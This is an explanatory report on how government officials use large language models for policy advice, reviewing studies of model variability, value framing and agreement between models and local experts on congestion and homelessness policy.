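# Large language models as advisers in public policy: how framing, model choice and local context change the advice

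## How officials use language models for policy advice

A large language model is a computer system, trained on a very large body of text, that writes answers to written requests. Most people encounter it as a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. Governments use these systems for many tasks, from transcribing meetings to answering the public's questions about services. Policy advice is a narrower use, in which a minister, an adviser or a city employee asks a model what policy to adopt, or asks for a summary, list of options or briefing that someone will use to choose one. A person still makes the decision, but the model has helped determine what that person reads beforehand.

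### How a model produces an answer

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write: the question, any documents that come with it, and any instructions that the provider or the office has added. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and a token averages about three quarters of an English word. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the answer so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

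The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explains in *Redbox*, its public record of a chatbot for civil servants, that developers first train a model to predict the next word in existing writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and to favour some kinds of answer over others. The trained model therefore composes its advice on congestion charges or rent control each time it is asked, rather than looking up a stored verdict.

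The same prompt can bring different answers on different runs because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model calculates. Suppose that after the words "The best approach is" a model gives a 55% chance to a token that leads towards road charges and a 30% chance to one that leads towards better buses. If an official sent the same prompt a hundred times, about 55 answers would open in favour of charges and about 30 in favour of buses. The model calculates the rest of each answer from the text so far, so an answer that opens with charges tends to go on to argue for them. An official who asks once sees one fluent argument, with no sign that another run could have favoured the other option. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, though some variation often remains, and people who use an ordinary chat window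 usually cannot change the setting.

Users normally can't see the whole prompt. The company that provides a chatbot, or the office that runs it, can put standing instructions before every question to set the model's role, tone or format, or the subjects it should avoid. DSIT kept these instructions to a minimum in Redbox because detailed ones suited some tasks but produced confusing answers in others. Other tools have more built in. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), a study for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes government chatbots with ready-made functions such as setting out information as a Cabinet note. Such instructions can affect the substance of the advice as well as its layout. If an office tells its chatbot always to give one clear recommendation, a close choice between two policies will look easy to the reader.

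A model also has no information of its own from after its training ended. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes this process for the UK government's experimental public chatbot. Redbox instead let civil servants upload their own documents. It did not search the internet, treated links as plain text and ignored images. DSIT noted that some users skipped the documents and expected the chat to work like a search engine, which risked giving them less reliable answers than a search would have.

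Retrieval gives a language model more facts to work with, but doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. Some tools run many web searches and then write a long report. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* that these reports look more credible than they are, and that readers will struggle to notice what has been left out.

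### Facts, values and local conditions

To recommend a policy, an adviser needs to know what it would cost, what it would achieve and the local conditions in which it would operate. The adviser also needs a ranking of values to decide whose gain counts for more when interests conflict, so even complete and accurate facts are not enough.

Helming and Marsh illustrate the second of these with an invented exchange about traffic in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, AlgorithmWatch's guidelines from June 2026. An official asks for the best approach to reducing urban traffic congestion. One possible answer is that congestion pricing, a charge for driving in busy areas or at busy times, is the most efficient solution because it cuts peak-hour traffic by 15–25% and raises money for public transport. Another is to expand public transport, on the grounds that it serves all income levels equally,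 reduces emissions and builds lasting infrastructure. Helming and Marsh regard both answers as factually defensible.

The facts in the two answers do not conflict. A city council could accept both that a charge would cut peak traffic by a fifth and that better buses would do more for people who cannot afford the charge. The answers differ because "best" means the largest reduction in traffic for the money in one and a fair spread of costs and benefits across incomes in the other. Later in the same guidelines, the fictional official asks for an approach that limits costs for low-income commuters, and the public transport answer appears. That request states how the official ranks these goals. The original question did not, so the model's answer had to supply a ranking, as it does for any neutral prompt (a request that states no goal or value beyond the question itself).

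Phrases that read like description can imply the ranking. Saying that public transport avoids "taxing existing behaviour", for example, assumes that the city ought to leave drivers' present habits alone. An economist who favours charges would reply that rush-hour drivers delay everyone else and pay nothing for it. The guidelines sensibly have the official send the 15–25% figure to analysts, but checking it does not resolve this disagreement.

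Local conditions can cause either congestion pricing or new bus services to fail. Congestion pricing requires the legal power to charge drivers, which a city may not have. Poorer residents mostly avoid the charge if they live near the centre and take the bus, but they pay it if high rents have pushed them to outer districts with one bus an hour. New bus services need drivers, depots and a continuing operating budget. A model can discuss these issues in general terms, but it cannot apply local facts that are missing from both its training data and the prompt. Gerald Young, who surveys public employees in the United States, told ICMA, the association of city and county managers, that models "are not going to be experts in your government". He was referring to local codes, the policy environment and the community.

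### Who asks, and for what

The best-documented case among ministers, though a disputed one, is that of Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. He told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with AI chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks it to put them in order and add two or three more, thinks about the result and repeats the process, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch then filed a freedom of information request for the prompts he had written as minister. His ministry replied that he had not so far used chatbots in that role, which on its reading meant there was nothing to disclose. The two statements are compatible only if a minister's thinking about his own field counts as a private activity, which Marsh finds hard to accept. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has also described trying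 an AI tool, which he did not name, on a real legislative project, a pension reform. He said he was astonished at what it offered, down to specific wording.

The United Kingdom has gone further by releasing what a minister typed into ChatGPT. New Scientist asked for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, the department at first refused, saying the history included personal exchanges, and the magazine then narrowed its request to official use. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions and their answers. In two, Kyle asked about podcasts he might appear on, and in four he asked for explanations of antimatter, quantum and (twice) digital inclusion. He worded the two questions on digital inclusion differently and received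 a five-part list the first time and a single paragraph the second, with much the same content. Because the wording changed, it is unclear how much of the difference was run-to-run variation.

Kyle's remaining question, the only one about policy, was why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. The answer gave ten reasons without citing sources, then listed possible solutions he had not requested, including government grants and subsidies, training programmes and awareness campaigns. Willison would expect such an answer to be roughly the average of what people had published before the model's training cutoff, which was September 2023 for the model he assumed Kyle had used. He thinks the tool would have served Kyle better for brainstorming, or for working out which departments and business groups to contact. He also points out that nobody can tell from the logs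 whether Kyle relied on the answer.

DSIT stated in a later reply that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* records no logged access by its ministers from government-managed devices. Neither reply covers ministers' private use, and the Scottish count also excludes personal phones and all other chatbots. In the United States, public-records requests have also led to the release of some city staff's chat logs.

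Civil servants below ministerial level have had their own chatbots. Redbox let UK officials choose between models from several companies and use them on sensitive documents. It had about 2,000 users in February 2025 and more than 6,000 by that summer. By October the government was winding it down because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Cabinet Office chose Google's Gemini to replace it. The Department for Business and Trade kept developing its own version, which *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes as a set of tools for particular tasks. One of them, the Submissions Checker, reviews the papers that officials send to ministers. A policy adviser praised it for challenging "the clarity of argument and evidence bases". This is one user's opinion, and there is no measure of whether the papers improved. Still, the task is close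 to policy advice, because a model comments on what counts as a good argument before the minister sees it.

O'Brien (2025), in *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT*, reported that San José, California, had spent more than $35,000 on 89 ChatGPT licences. The mayor, Matt Mahan, openly used the chatbot for background memos and to help draft a $5.6 billion budget, and his aides used it for talking points. Mahan also insisted that a person independently check its output. Irish departments are more restrictive. They let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid using them to answer members of parliament or journalists, according to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. In the United States, Democratic lawmakers questioned President Trump's reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy, according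 to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

Survey estimates of how many public servants use AI vary with the question asked. In Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which Google sponsored, 74% of 3,335 public servants in ten countries said they used AI. Use varied widely between countries, and Min (2026) reports that nearly half of the French respondents had never used it at work. Gallup found that 43% of US public employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed 2,000 state and local employees in the United States and found that 46% used AI tools in their work and 17% used them daily. In NYSAC's *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), 63% of 299 county employees reported using generative tools, with ChatGPT by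 far the most common.

All of these surveys count use of any kind, and most use is routine. LPIP Hub's *AI in Local Government*, a review of 101 published case studies, found language models strongest in note-taking, transcription, drafting and translation. No survey cited here separately counts officials who ask a model which policy to choose, so their share is unknown. Two findings suggest that such use would be hard to observe anyway. Among enthusiastic users whose employers provided few approved tools, 70% told Public First that they used AI for work without their manager's knowledge. Young told ICMA that 28% of respondents in MissionSquare's survey said people rarely or never reviewed the AI's results.

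The most famous suspected case of chatbot influence on policy is the set of tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Outside observers worked out a formula that reproduced many of the numbers, and found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. Marsh, who retells the episode, calls it "admittedly unprovable" as an example of chatbot influence. The match does not show that the formula came from a chatbot, since an official could have thought of such a simple formula without help.

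Officials need a practical way to tell when a model's contribution matters. Helming and Marsh propose asking whether it could affect the goal, whose interests come first, the account of causes, the options and trade-offs, or the justification for a recommendation. Copying figures from a report into a table will usually affect none of these. Asking for the best way to reduce congestion can affect them all, so the official needs to judge whether the answer, and the way they obtained it, justify giving it any weight.

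## Deciding which policy tasks to give a model

An official working on a congestion charge could give a model any of seven tasks: collect reports on charges in other cities, interpret the figures in one report, synthesise the reports into a single account, draft the briefing, list ways to cut traffic, score each option against the city's aims, or recommend one. Each task depends more on judgement than the one before and leaves the official less to check against a document. The order is rough because drafting can take little judgement, as with a letter explaining a charge the council has already adopted, or a great deal, as with a paper arguing for a charge it has not yet discussed.

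In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) treat the first four of these tasks as the functions of policymaking: collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting. The researchers, from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, see policymaking as a way of handling more information than anyone has time to read. They think models may be best at drafting. They don't include listing options, scoring them or recommending one among the functions, but they don't forbid using models for these tasks.

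Their five principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The last two columns of the table apply them to the congestion charge.

| Principle | What officials must do | Rules in | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose the model, data and infrastructure, and stay able to work without it | Searching consultation responses with a tool the transport team has chosen | Using whatever assistant came with the office software because it is there |
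| Rigour | Treat output as unverified until someone checks it against original sources and expert judgement | Quoting a traffic figure that an analyst has traced to its source | Citing a figure because it appears in the model's summary |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to | A recommendation that the head of transport signs and can defend | "The model recommended it" as a reason |
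| Fairness | Look for people and views the model under-represents, and bring them in from elsewhere | A summary of objections, plus interviews with night workers | Treating that summary as the full range of opinion |
| Transparency | Disclose the model's role, in more detail as it moves from wording to substance | A short note about grammar, or a full account of exemptions the model proposed | Silence about a model that shaped the options |

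Only control can rule out a task, because it includes the decision whether to use a model at all. The other four set conditions for using one, and these become harder to meet as the task moves towards a recommendation. An official can check a quotation against the report it came from but cannot look up whether a charge is the city's best option, so rigour on that question has to come from people who know the subject and the place.

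Fourie and colleagues followed their own disclosure rule. They state that a model helped them collect and synthesise sources, wrote the first draft of their summary table, criticised parts of the text and helped with the final edit. They also say they verified all claims and sources.

### Collecting, interpreting and synthesising material

Models can read far more than a policy team can. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, built a tool that sorts posts from the discussion site Reddit into themes, and gave it to 11 experienced policy researchers. The researchers saw it as a quick, rough input to their work, and some were sceptical because Reddit users are not a cross-section of the public. Liu and colleagues then ran a larger version on the economic effects of AI. They drew 122,191 quotations from about 5.5 million posts, and separately had a chatbot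 interview 1,058 adults in the United States. The method recovered many of the themes in authoritative policy reports, along with concerns particular to certain communities. A city could use it to learn that delivery drivers worry about a charge, but could not work out from Reddit posts what proportion of residents agree.

Interpreting evidence often means deciding what caused what, and newer models can differ sharply from older ones at this task. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies and events whose effects social scientists had already measured. In 21 of these cases, the result goes against common expectation. For example, fining parents who collected their children late from daycare made lateness more common, because parents who had felt morally obliged to arrive on time could now pay to be late.

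He put each case to each model ten times in each of five wordings, for 8,000 answers in all. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was right 67.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, 96.3%. The gap was wider on surprising cases where the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. GPT-4.1 scored 43.2% on these and GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%. Guessing would score 33%. But a later release isn't always better. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the four, scored 74.7% overall, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

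Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on those surprising cases from 69% to only 71.9%, because a model that was wrong tended to be wrong in the same way each time. Accuracy on questions about the direction of an effect fell from 72% to 34.2% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. The studies were also prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data. There is no published result for a model to learn from when a city introduces a charge for the first time, so even a score of 96.3% is weak evidence that a model could predict the charge's effect.

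When policy documents are synthesised, someone has to decide which points belong together. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge compared four ways of doing this with 63 United Nations documents on AI. Five experts labelled passages by hand and grouped the labels into themes. A statistical program grouped words that tend to appear together into 14 rough topics, with no supporting quotations. A customised GPT-4 in a chat window, following a protocol from Turobov, Coyle and Harding's *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024), produced 713 labels, each with a quotation, from which the researchers built 12 themes. Finally, a script that sent every document to a GPT model produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine.

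All four methods covered the same main subjects, such as human rights and security, but the experts caught relationships and assumptions not stated in the texts. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods, because each offers a different balance of speed, cost, depth and oversight. They recommend the chat-window method as the default, with analysts developing the themes. An office whose rules forbid sending documents to an outside company could not use that method.

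Even with the script, the researchers had to make an important judgement when they set the criteria for merging 57 themes into nine. Suppose a city did the same with objections to a congestion charge. One rule could put "no night buses" under public transport and "cost to cleaners" under prices, while another could put both under night workers. Councillors would then read a different account of the objections, even though the model, documents and labels were the same. Turobov and Coyle point out that using a better model does not determine who writes those rules.

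### Drafting the reasons for a policy

A model that writes the reasons for a policy contributes to its substance, which it need not do when tidying the wording of a policy paper. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals without their official explanatory memoranda. They asked each model to write the most likely explanation for each proposal five times, for 450 answers in total. Another model then scored how close each answer came to the official memorandum, from 1 to 5.

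Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini, all from the second half of 2025, averaged about 4.6. Three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Scores also varied by proposal. Proposals that put EU directives into national law or made procedural changes averaged 4.53, because their explanations follow a familiar template. A proposal to reserve money for one religious institution averaged 3.93. Its reasons lay in domestic politics, but the models gave plausible general reasons instead.

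These scores probably overstate how well the models did. The scoring model never gave a score below 3, and it tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.56), and the three leading models wrote longer answers. A high score also means only that an answer resembles the official reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers and wrong dates. Officials should worry most about proposals like the religious one. If a model can write a respectable explanation for a bill without knowing its real purpose, that explanation is poor evidence that the bill is a good idea.

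### Listing and scoring options

An official can reject any option on a model's list, so the greater danger is that the list omits an important option or objection. Models can also help fill such gaps. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built a tool that follows a meeting and offers comments that an absent group might make. They tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, where participants and facilitators found that it started new discussions. This is a good use, provided that nobody mistakes the model's comments for consultation with the absent group.

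RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small project in which a model wrote a strategy for reducing violent crime, then played several stakeholders who assessed it and suggested improvements. The model kept the suggestions that made the strategy fit the requirements better, then repeated the process. The case study is in RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025). John Hollywood, the RAND scientist who describes the project, considers the draft more detailed and closer to the evidence than the answer to a simple request, but suited only to starting a discussion. That limit seems right, because the same model wrote the strategy, played its critics and decided which criticisms to accept. Further rounds could not add a local objection that the model had no way of knowing.

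Scoring policy options requires ranking values, because the total depends on how much each criterion counts. Suppose a congestion charge scores 9 out of 10 for reducing traffic and 4 for fairness, while better buses score 5 and 8. With equal weights, both average 6.5. The charge scores higher, 7.0 to 6.2, if traffic counts for 60% of the total, but buses score higher, 6.8 to 6.0, if fairness does.

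Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, used GPT-4 (first released in March 2023) to score 13 local climate policies from 1 to 10 on 11 equally weighted criteria, nine about quality of life and two about climate. They then ranked the policies with TOPSIS, a method that compares each policy with an imaginary ideal policy that has the best score on every criterion and an imaginary worst policy that has the lowest score on every criterion. If d⁺ is a policy's distance from the ideal and d⁻ its distance from the worst, its result is d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻), which runs from 0 to 1, with higher results being better.

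"Complete streets" policies, which design roads for pedestrians, cyclists and bus passengers as well as drivers, ranked first with a score of 0.782, and residential electric cooking ranked last with 0.330. The order depended on the criteria used. Electric municipal vehicles ranked seventh on all 11 criteria together but second on the two climate criteria alone.

For comparison, members of the research group, mostly students rather than experts, scored a similar set of policies on the nine quality-of-life criteria. Eleven policies were in both sets. GPT-4 and the group ranked the same four highest, and Bina and colleagues conclude that the two roughly agreed and that GPT-4's scores can serve as a starting point for deliberation. But there was no real agreement on the other seven policies. On the quality-of-life criteria, the two rankings put 11 of the 21 possible pairs in opposite orders,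 about as many as two unrelated rankings would. The group placed food rescue, which passes on surplus food, fifth of the 11, while GPT-4 placed it last. A city could use such a ranking to decide what to discuss first, but should not use it to drop the bottom half.

The scores can also mislead. Models' scores are often skewed and bunched towards the middle of the scale, according to *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), so small and perhaps accidental differences decide the ranking. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had a model rate policy documents out of five stars for a tool called Policy Atlas. The ratings were inconsistent, and users often could not tell how the tool had reached them, so Nesta decided that a star rating was not enough on its own.

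Some researchers have models supply the weights as well. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes a procedure in which several copies of a model act as experts. It removes outlying answers and moves the group's weights towards the average until the level of agreement stops changing. Because the procedure itself produces this agreement, the agreement is not evidence that the weights are right. In the traffic example, the weights determine whether drivers pay a charge, which is a choice for the council. The stakes are higher when a model ranks individual households instead of policies, as discussed under stability.

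### Recommending a policy

In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care, adoption and serious incidents involving children. They gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3) the evidence behind each recommendation and asked them to write their own. Experts then rated GPT-4o's answers for a sample of 240 recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 3, the answers scored about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for closeness to the human recommendation. The experts judged about 60% of them practical enough to put into policy.

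It is hard to judge the 60% figure without a matching one for the human recommendations, which Edwards and colleagues describe as often poor. The models also had an easier task than an official would. Two people had already picked out the evidence in each report and matched it to a recommendation, so the models never had to decide which facts in a long document mattered. Subject experts wrote a prompt that did better than a generic one on most automatic measures. They asked for a concise recommendation that would resolve the problems in the evidence, and told the model to leave out context and the rationale that an official would need to judge the advice.

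Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, compared models' policy proposals with researchers' proposals. They took ten papers from a leading Chinese social security journal, on subjects such as pensions, care for older people and insurance for delivery riders. They removed the policy recommendations, gave the preceding text to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and asked for practical proposals. For each paper, three experts then ranked the two models' proposals and the paper's original recommendations, without knowing which was which.

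DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine papers and second on the other. GPT-4o came last on nine, and the researchers usually came in between. The experts described DeepSeek-R1's proposals as comprehensive, specific and novel, with numerical targets. For delivery riders, it suggested lower pension contributions for those earning under 60% of the local average wage, and fines of two to three times the contributions that platforms had avoided. The experts found its proposals weaker than the researchers' on cost, likely resistance and risk. In the delivery-rider case, it simply asserted that costs would be controllable and resistance low. GPT-4o was vaguer, for example proposing more community care for disabled older people without addressing China's shortage of three million care workers.

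One step in the experiment may have helped DeepSeek-R1. The models wrote in bullet points and the researchers in paragraphs, so the format would have revealed whether a model or a researcher wrote each proposal. To prevent this, Ke and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points, and had people check that the meaning was preserved. The experts therefore compared DeepSeek-R1's own proposals with its summaries of the researchers' proposals. Condensing can remove reasons, qualifications and detail, and the experts rewarded detail, among other things.

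Ke and colleagues suggest that Chinese training data explains DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o. The lead could also arise because DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, works through a problem in writing before it answers, while GPT-4o, from May 2024, does not. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Newer models have replaced all of those tested in these two experiments. He's results suggest that some of the newer models explain the effects of policies much better, so an official should not assume that they are as vague as GPT-4o. They may still have DeepSeek-R1's weakness in judging cost and resistance, because that takes facts about budgets, staff and opponents, which a model may not have however well it reasons. Neither experiment tested whether a model picks the same option as people who work in a particular place, as the comparison with homelessness experts does.

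### Checking a request before sending it

The type of task is only a first guide to how much care a request needs. Merging themes can remove a group's complaint from a briefing, even though it sounds clerical. Helming and Marsh's question about a model's influence is more useful when an official asks it about each request. Could the model's answer change any of the following?

- The goal, for instance from cutting traffic to raising money.
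- Whose interests count, for instance if a summary of objections leaves out night workers.
- The causal story, for instance if it blames congestion on narrow roads when the real trouble is a lack of buses.
- The options considered, for instance if a list omits a charge that applies only to lorries.
- The justification, for instance if a draft defends the charge on grounds the council never discussed.

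If the answer to all five questions is no, the official can check the facts and wording as usual. If any answer is yes, the checks in the later sections apply, such as comparing the advice with local experts' views and asking the model again in different words. The official should repeat the test whenever someone uses a text for a new purpose. A background summary can later become the justification in a council paper, even if nobody asked the model for a recommendation.

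## Comparing a model with local experts: homelessness policy in four cities

An office can check a model's policy advice before relying on it by asking people who know the place to consider the same decisions and comparing the answers. Le Coz, Liu and colleagues did this for homelessness policy in *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025). The researchers, from the United Nations University Institute in Macau and IBM Research, had six models choose among policies for Barcelona in Spain, Johannesburg in South Africa, South Bend in the United States and Macau in China. Experts in every city except Macau ranked some of the same policies.

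The study first appeared in September 2025. Le Coz and colleagues revised it in January 2026, adding a second expert's rankings of local scenarios and a better way of comparing the models' reasons. The agreement figures below come from the September version.

### The decisions and how the researchers wrote them

The study has 170 scenarios, 40 for each city and 10 with no named place. In each one, a non-profit organisation has to choose between four policies. In a Barcelona scenario, the city has received €24 million of European recovery money for urgent housing, and the organisation must recommend one way to spend it:

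- Build 92 more prefabricated container homes at Plaça de les Glòries, giving priority to rough sleepers with chronic illnesses.
- Spend two-thirds on existing flats in neighbouring towns, as permanent homes with individual support, and use the rest to guarantee rents to private landlords.
- Create 600 time-limited rent vouchers and pair them with job coaching.
- Buy the Glòries land for a trust run by residents, with 50 permanent cooperative flats, urban farms and cultural studios.

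None of these is plainly wrong. The vouchers would reach the most households but would expire, and people in the container homes would eventually have to move again. The scenario also leaves out facts a local adviser would want. If the whole grant went on 92 container homes, each would cost about €261,000, and someone who knows Barcelona's building costs could say whether that is reasonable.

Le Coz and colleagues wrote one Barcelona scenario with the help of experts, then had GPT-4.1 write the others. They told it to use documented situations or plausible invented ones, and afterwards removed duplicates and corrected factual errors. GPT-4.1 was also one of the six models that answered the scenarios, so it was choosing among options it had mostly written itself. The experts ranked the options independently, so GPT-4.1 did not set the standard for its own test, as the revised study clarifies.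 But its scenarios limited the experts to four policies, and they could not propose a fifth.

The researchers based the options on the Capability Approach, a theory of human welfare that the economist Amartya Sen developed and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended. It judges people's welfare by what they can do and be, rather than by what they own. Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, illustrate this with a bicycle, which helps its owner get around only if the owner can ride, the law permits cycling and snow does not block the roads.

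Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving freely and being safe from violence
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form an idea of a good life and plan for it
- affiliation, meaning the ability to live among others as an equal
- other species, meaning a life in contact with animals and nature
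- play
- control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work

On this view, homelessness deprives people of several capabilities, and a bed for the night restores only some of them. Each policy in the study is labelled with the capabilities it mainly restores.

### The models, the instruction and the experts

The six models were GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini from OpenAI, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, DeepSeek V3, Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral, and Granite 3.1 8B from IBM. The instruction began "Act as an expert policymaker" and gave the goal as "to study the decision scenario and to propose your top policy" from those listed. Each model had to give the number of its chosen option and a brief justification. In a separate task, it had to rank all four options.

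This prompt is neutral, since the only goal it names is to help alleviate homelessness. The two GPT models received a longer version that asked them to summarise the dilemma, identify the capabilities each policy restores, weigh the advantages and disadvantages, and then answer. Some of the difference between GPT-4.1 and, say, Llama could therefore come from the prompt. A replication should give every model the same prompt.

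The experts were practitioners or scholars who worked closely with non-profit organisations in their city. Each expert ranked the options in 10 of their city's 40 scenarios and in the 10 scenarios with no named place. Le Coz and colleagues told them there was no single correct answer and that they should draw on their knowledge of the subject and the city as well as their ethical views.

### Two measures of agreement

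Top-choice agreement is the share of scenarios in which two advisers pick the same first option. With four options, a person choosing at random would match an expert 25% of the time on average, so a score has to be well above that to mean much.

Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. It takes every possible pair of options and checks whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four options make six pairs. Suppose an expert ranks the Barcelona options in the order containers, flats, vouchers, land trust, and a model ranks them flats, containers, vouchers, land trust. The only pair in opposite orders is containers and flats, so:

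tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings average 0. (Le Coz and colleagues call their measure a "distance", but a scale on which 1 means identical is the correlation described here.)

A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In the example, tau is fairly high even though the first choices differ. If the model had instead ranked the options containers, land trust, vouchers, flats, it would have shared the expert's first choice but reversed the order of the other three, for a tau of 0. Top-choice agreement matters most to a council that will adopt only one policy, but the full ranking matters if the council may need its second choice, for instance because the first turns out to be illegal.

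### How much the models and experts agreed

Across the 160 city scenarios, most pairs of models picked the same policy about 70–80% of the time. Granite, one of the smallest models, agreed with the others less often. Agreement on the full rankings followed a similar pattern. An office that switched between two of the larger models would therefore have received a different first recommendation in roughly a quarter of cases.

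The models' justifications seemed to differ more than their choices. In September, the researchers compared the justifications using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The scores were well below the 0.4 to 0.5 that people often take as moderate similarity. Low scores are weak evidence of different reasoning, since "prevents deaths" and "saves lives" mean much the same but share no words. The January revision replaced ROUGE-L with Sentence-BERT, which compares meaning.

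The comparison with experts focuses on GPT-4.1. The last column of the table gives the tau expected if two advisers agreed on first choices as often as shown but ordered the remaining options at random. That column is not from the study.

| Who is compared | Scenarios | Same first choice | Kendall's tau | Tau expected from first choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and the Johannesburg expert | 10 about Johannesburg | 50% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
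| GPT-4.1 and the South Bend expert | 10 about South Bend | 60% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 and the Johannesburg expert | 10 with no named place | 20% | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 and the South Bend expert | 10 with no named place | 60% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| The two experts | 10 with no named place | 40% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

When two advisers share a first choice, they also agree on the order of the three pairs that include it. If the order of the other options is random, tau averages 0.5 when the first choices match and −0.17 when they differ. For six matches in ten scenarios, the expected tau is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.17), or about 0.23.

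In South Bend, GPT-4.1 and the expert agreed on 60% of first choices, but the tau between their rankings was only 0.10. Le Coz and colleagues take this as a sign that the two had different priorities for the remaining options. They may be right, but ten scenarios are too few to show it. If GPT-4.1 had ranked the options at random, its average tau over ten scenarios would fall between about −0.3 and 0.3 in 95% of cases. Four of the five values in the table are inside that range, and the fifth is barely outside it. The figures therefore provide little evidence that GPT-4.1 and the experts agreed about anything except some first choices.

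The evidence on first choices is also thin. Five matches in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce five or more matches about 8% of the time, and six or more about 2%. GPT-4.1 probably did better than chance in South Bend, but we can't tell from these results whether it would agree with the expert on a third of such decisions or on most of them.

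The table has no row for Barcelona, but the simulation described below used three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert made different first choices. If those were the only ones, the two made the same first choice in the other seven. Le Coz and colleagues also report that the models agreed more with the experts in Barcelona and South Bend than with the one in Johannesburg. With one expert and ten scenarios per city, this could reflect a difference between the cities or between the three experts.

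These percentages may not apply to a city today for other reasons too. The researchers put every scenario to the models in English, which is not the main language of every city in the study. A Barcelona official who asked in Catalan and attached Catalan documents might get different advice. An office would also probably use a newer model now. A newer model would not necessarily agree with the experts more often, because the experts were ranking values as well as predicting effects.

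### Physical safety or a place in the community

The experts' first choices often aimed to restore practical reason (for example, through skills training) or affiliation (through peer support). GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect life, bodily health and bodily integrity.

In one South Bend scenario about people who live in their vehicles, GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park where they could sleep safely, while the expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms. The grants would take longer to help than the car park but would do more, because the car park would leave people living in their vehicles.

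A Johannesburg scenario about an open-air drug scene fits the pattern less well. The expert's first choice was a surge in "broken windows" policing, a crackdown on minor disorder intended to prevent serious crime. GPT-4.1 ranked that last, writing that it "risks rights for limited gain". It preferred a supervised consumption site, where people take drugs with staff on hand to prevent deaths. The study labels the policing option as restoring bodily integrity, one of the capabilities that GPT-4.1 supposedly favours more than the experts do. In this scenario, both chose a form of physical safety, but they differed over whose safety to put first and whether policing would achieve it.

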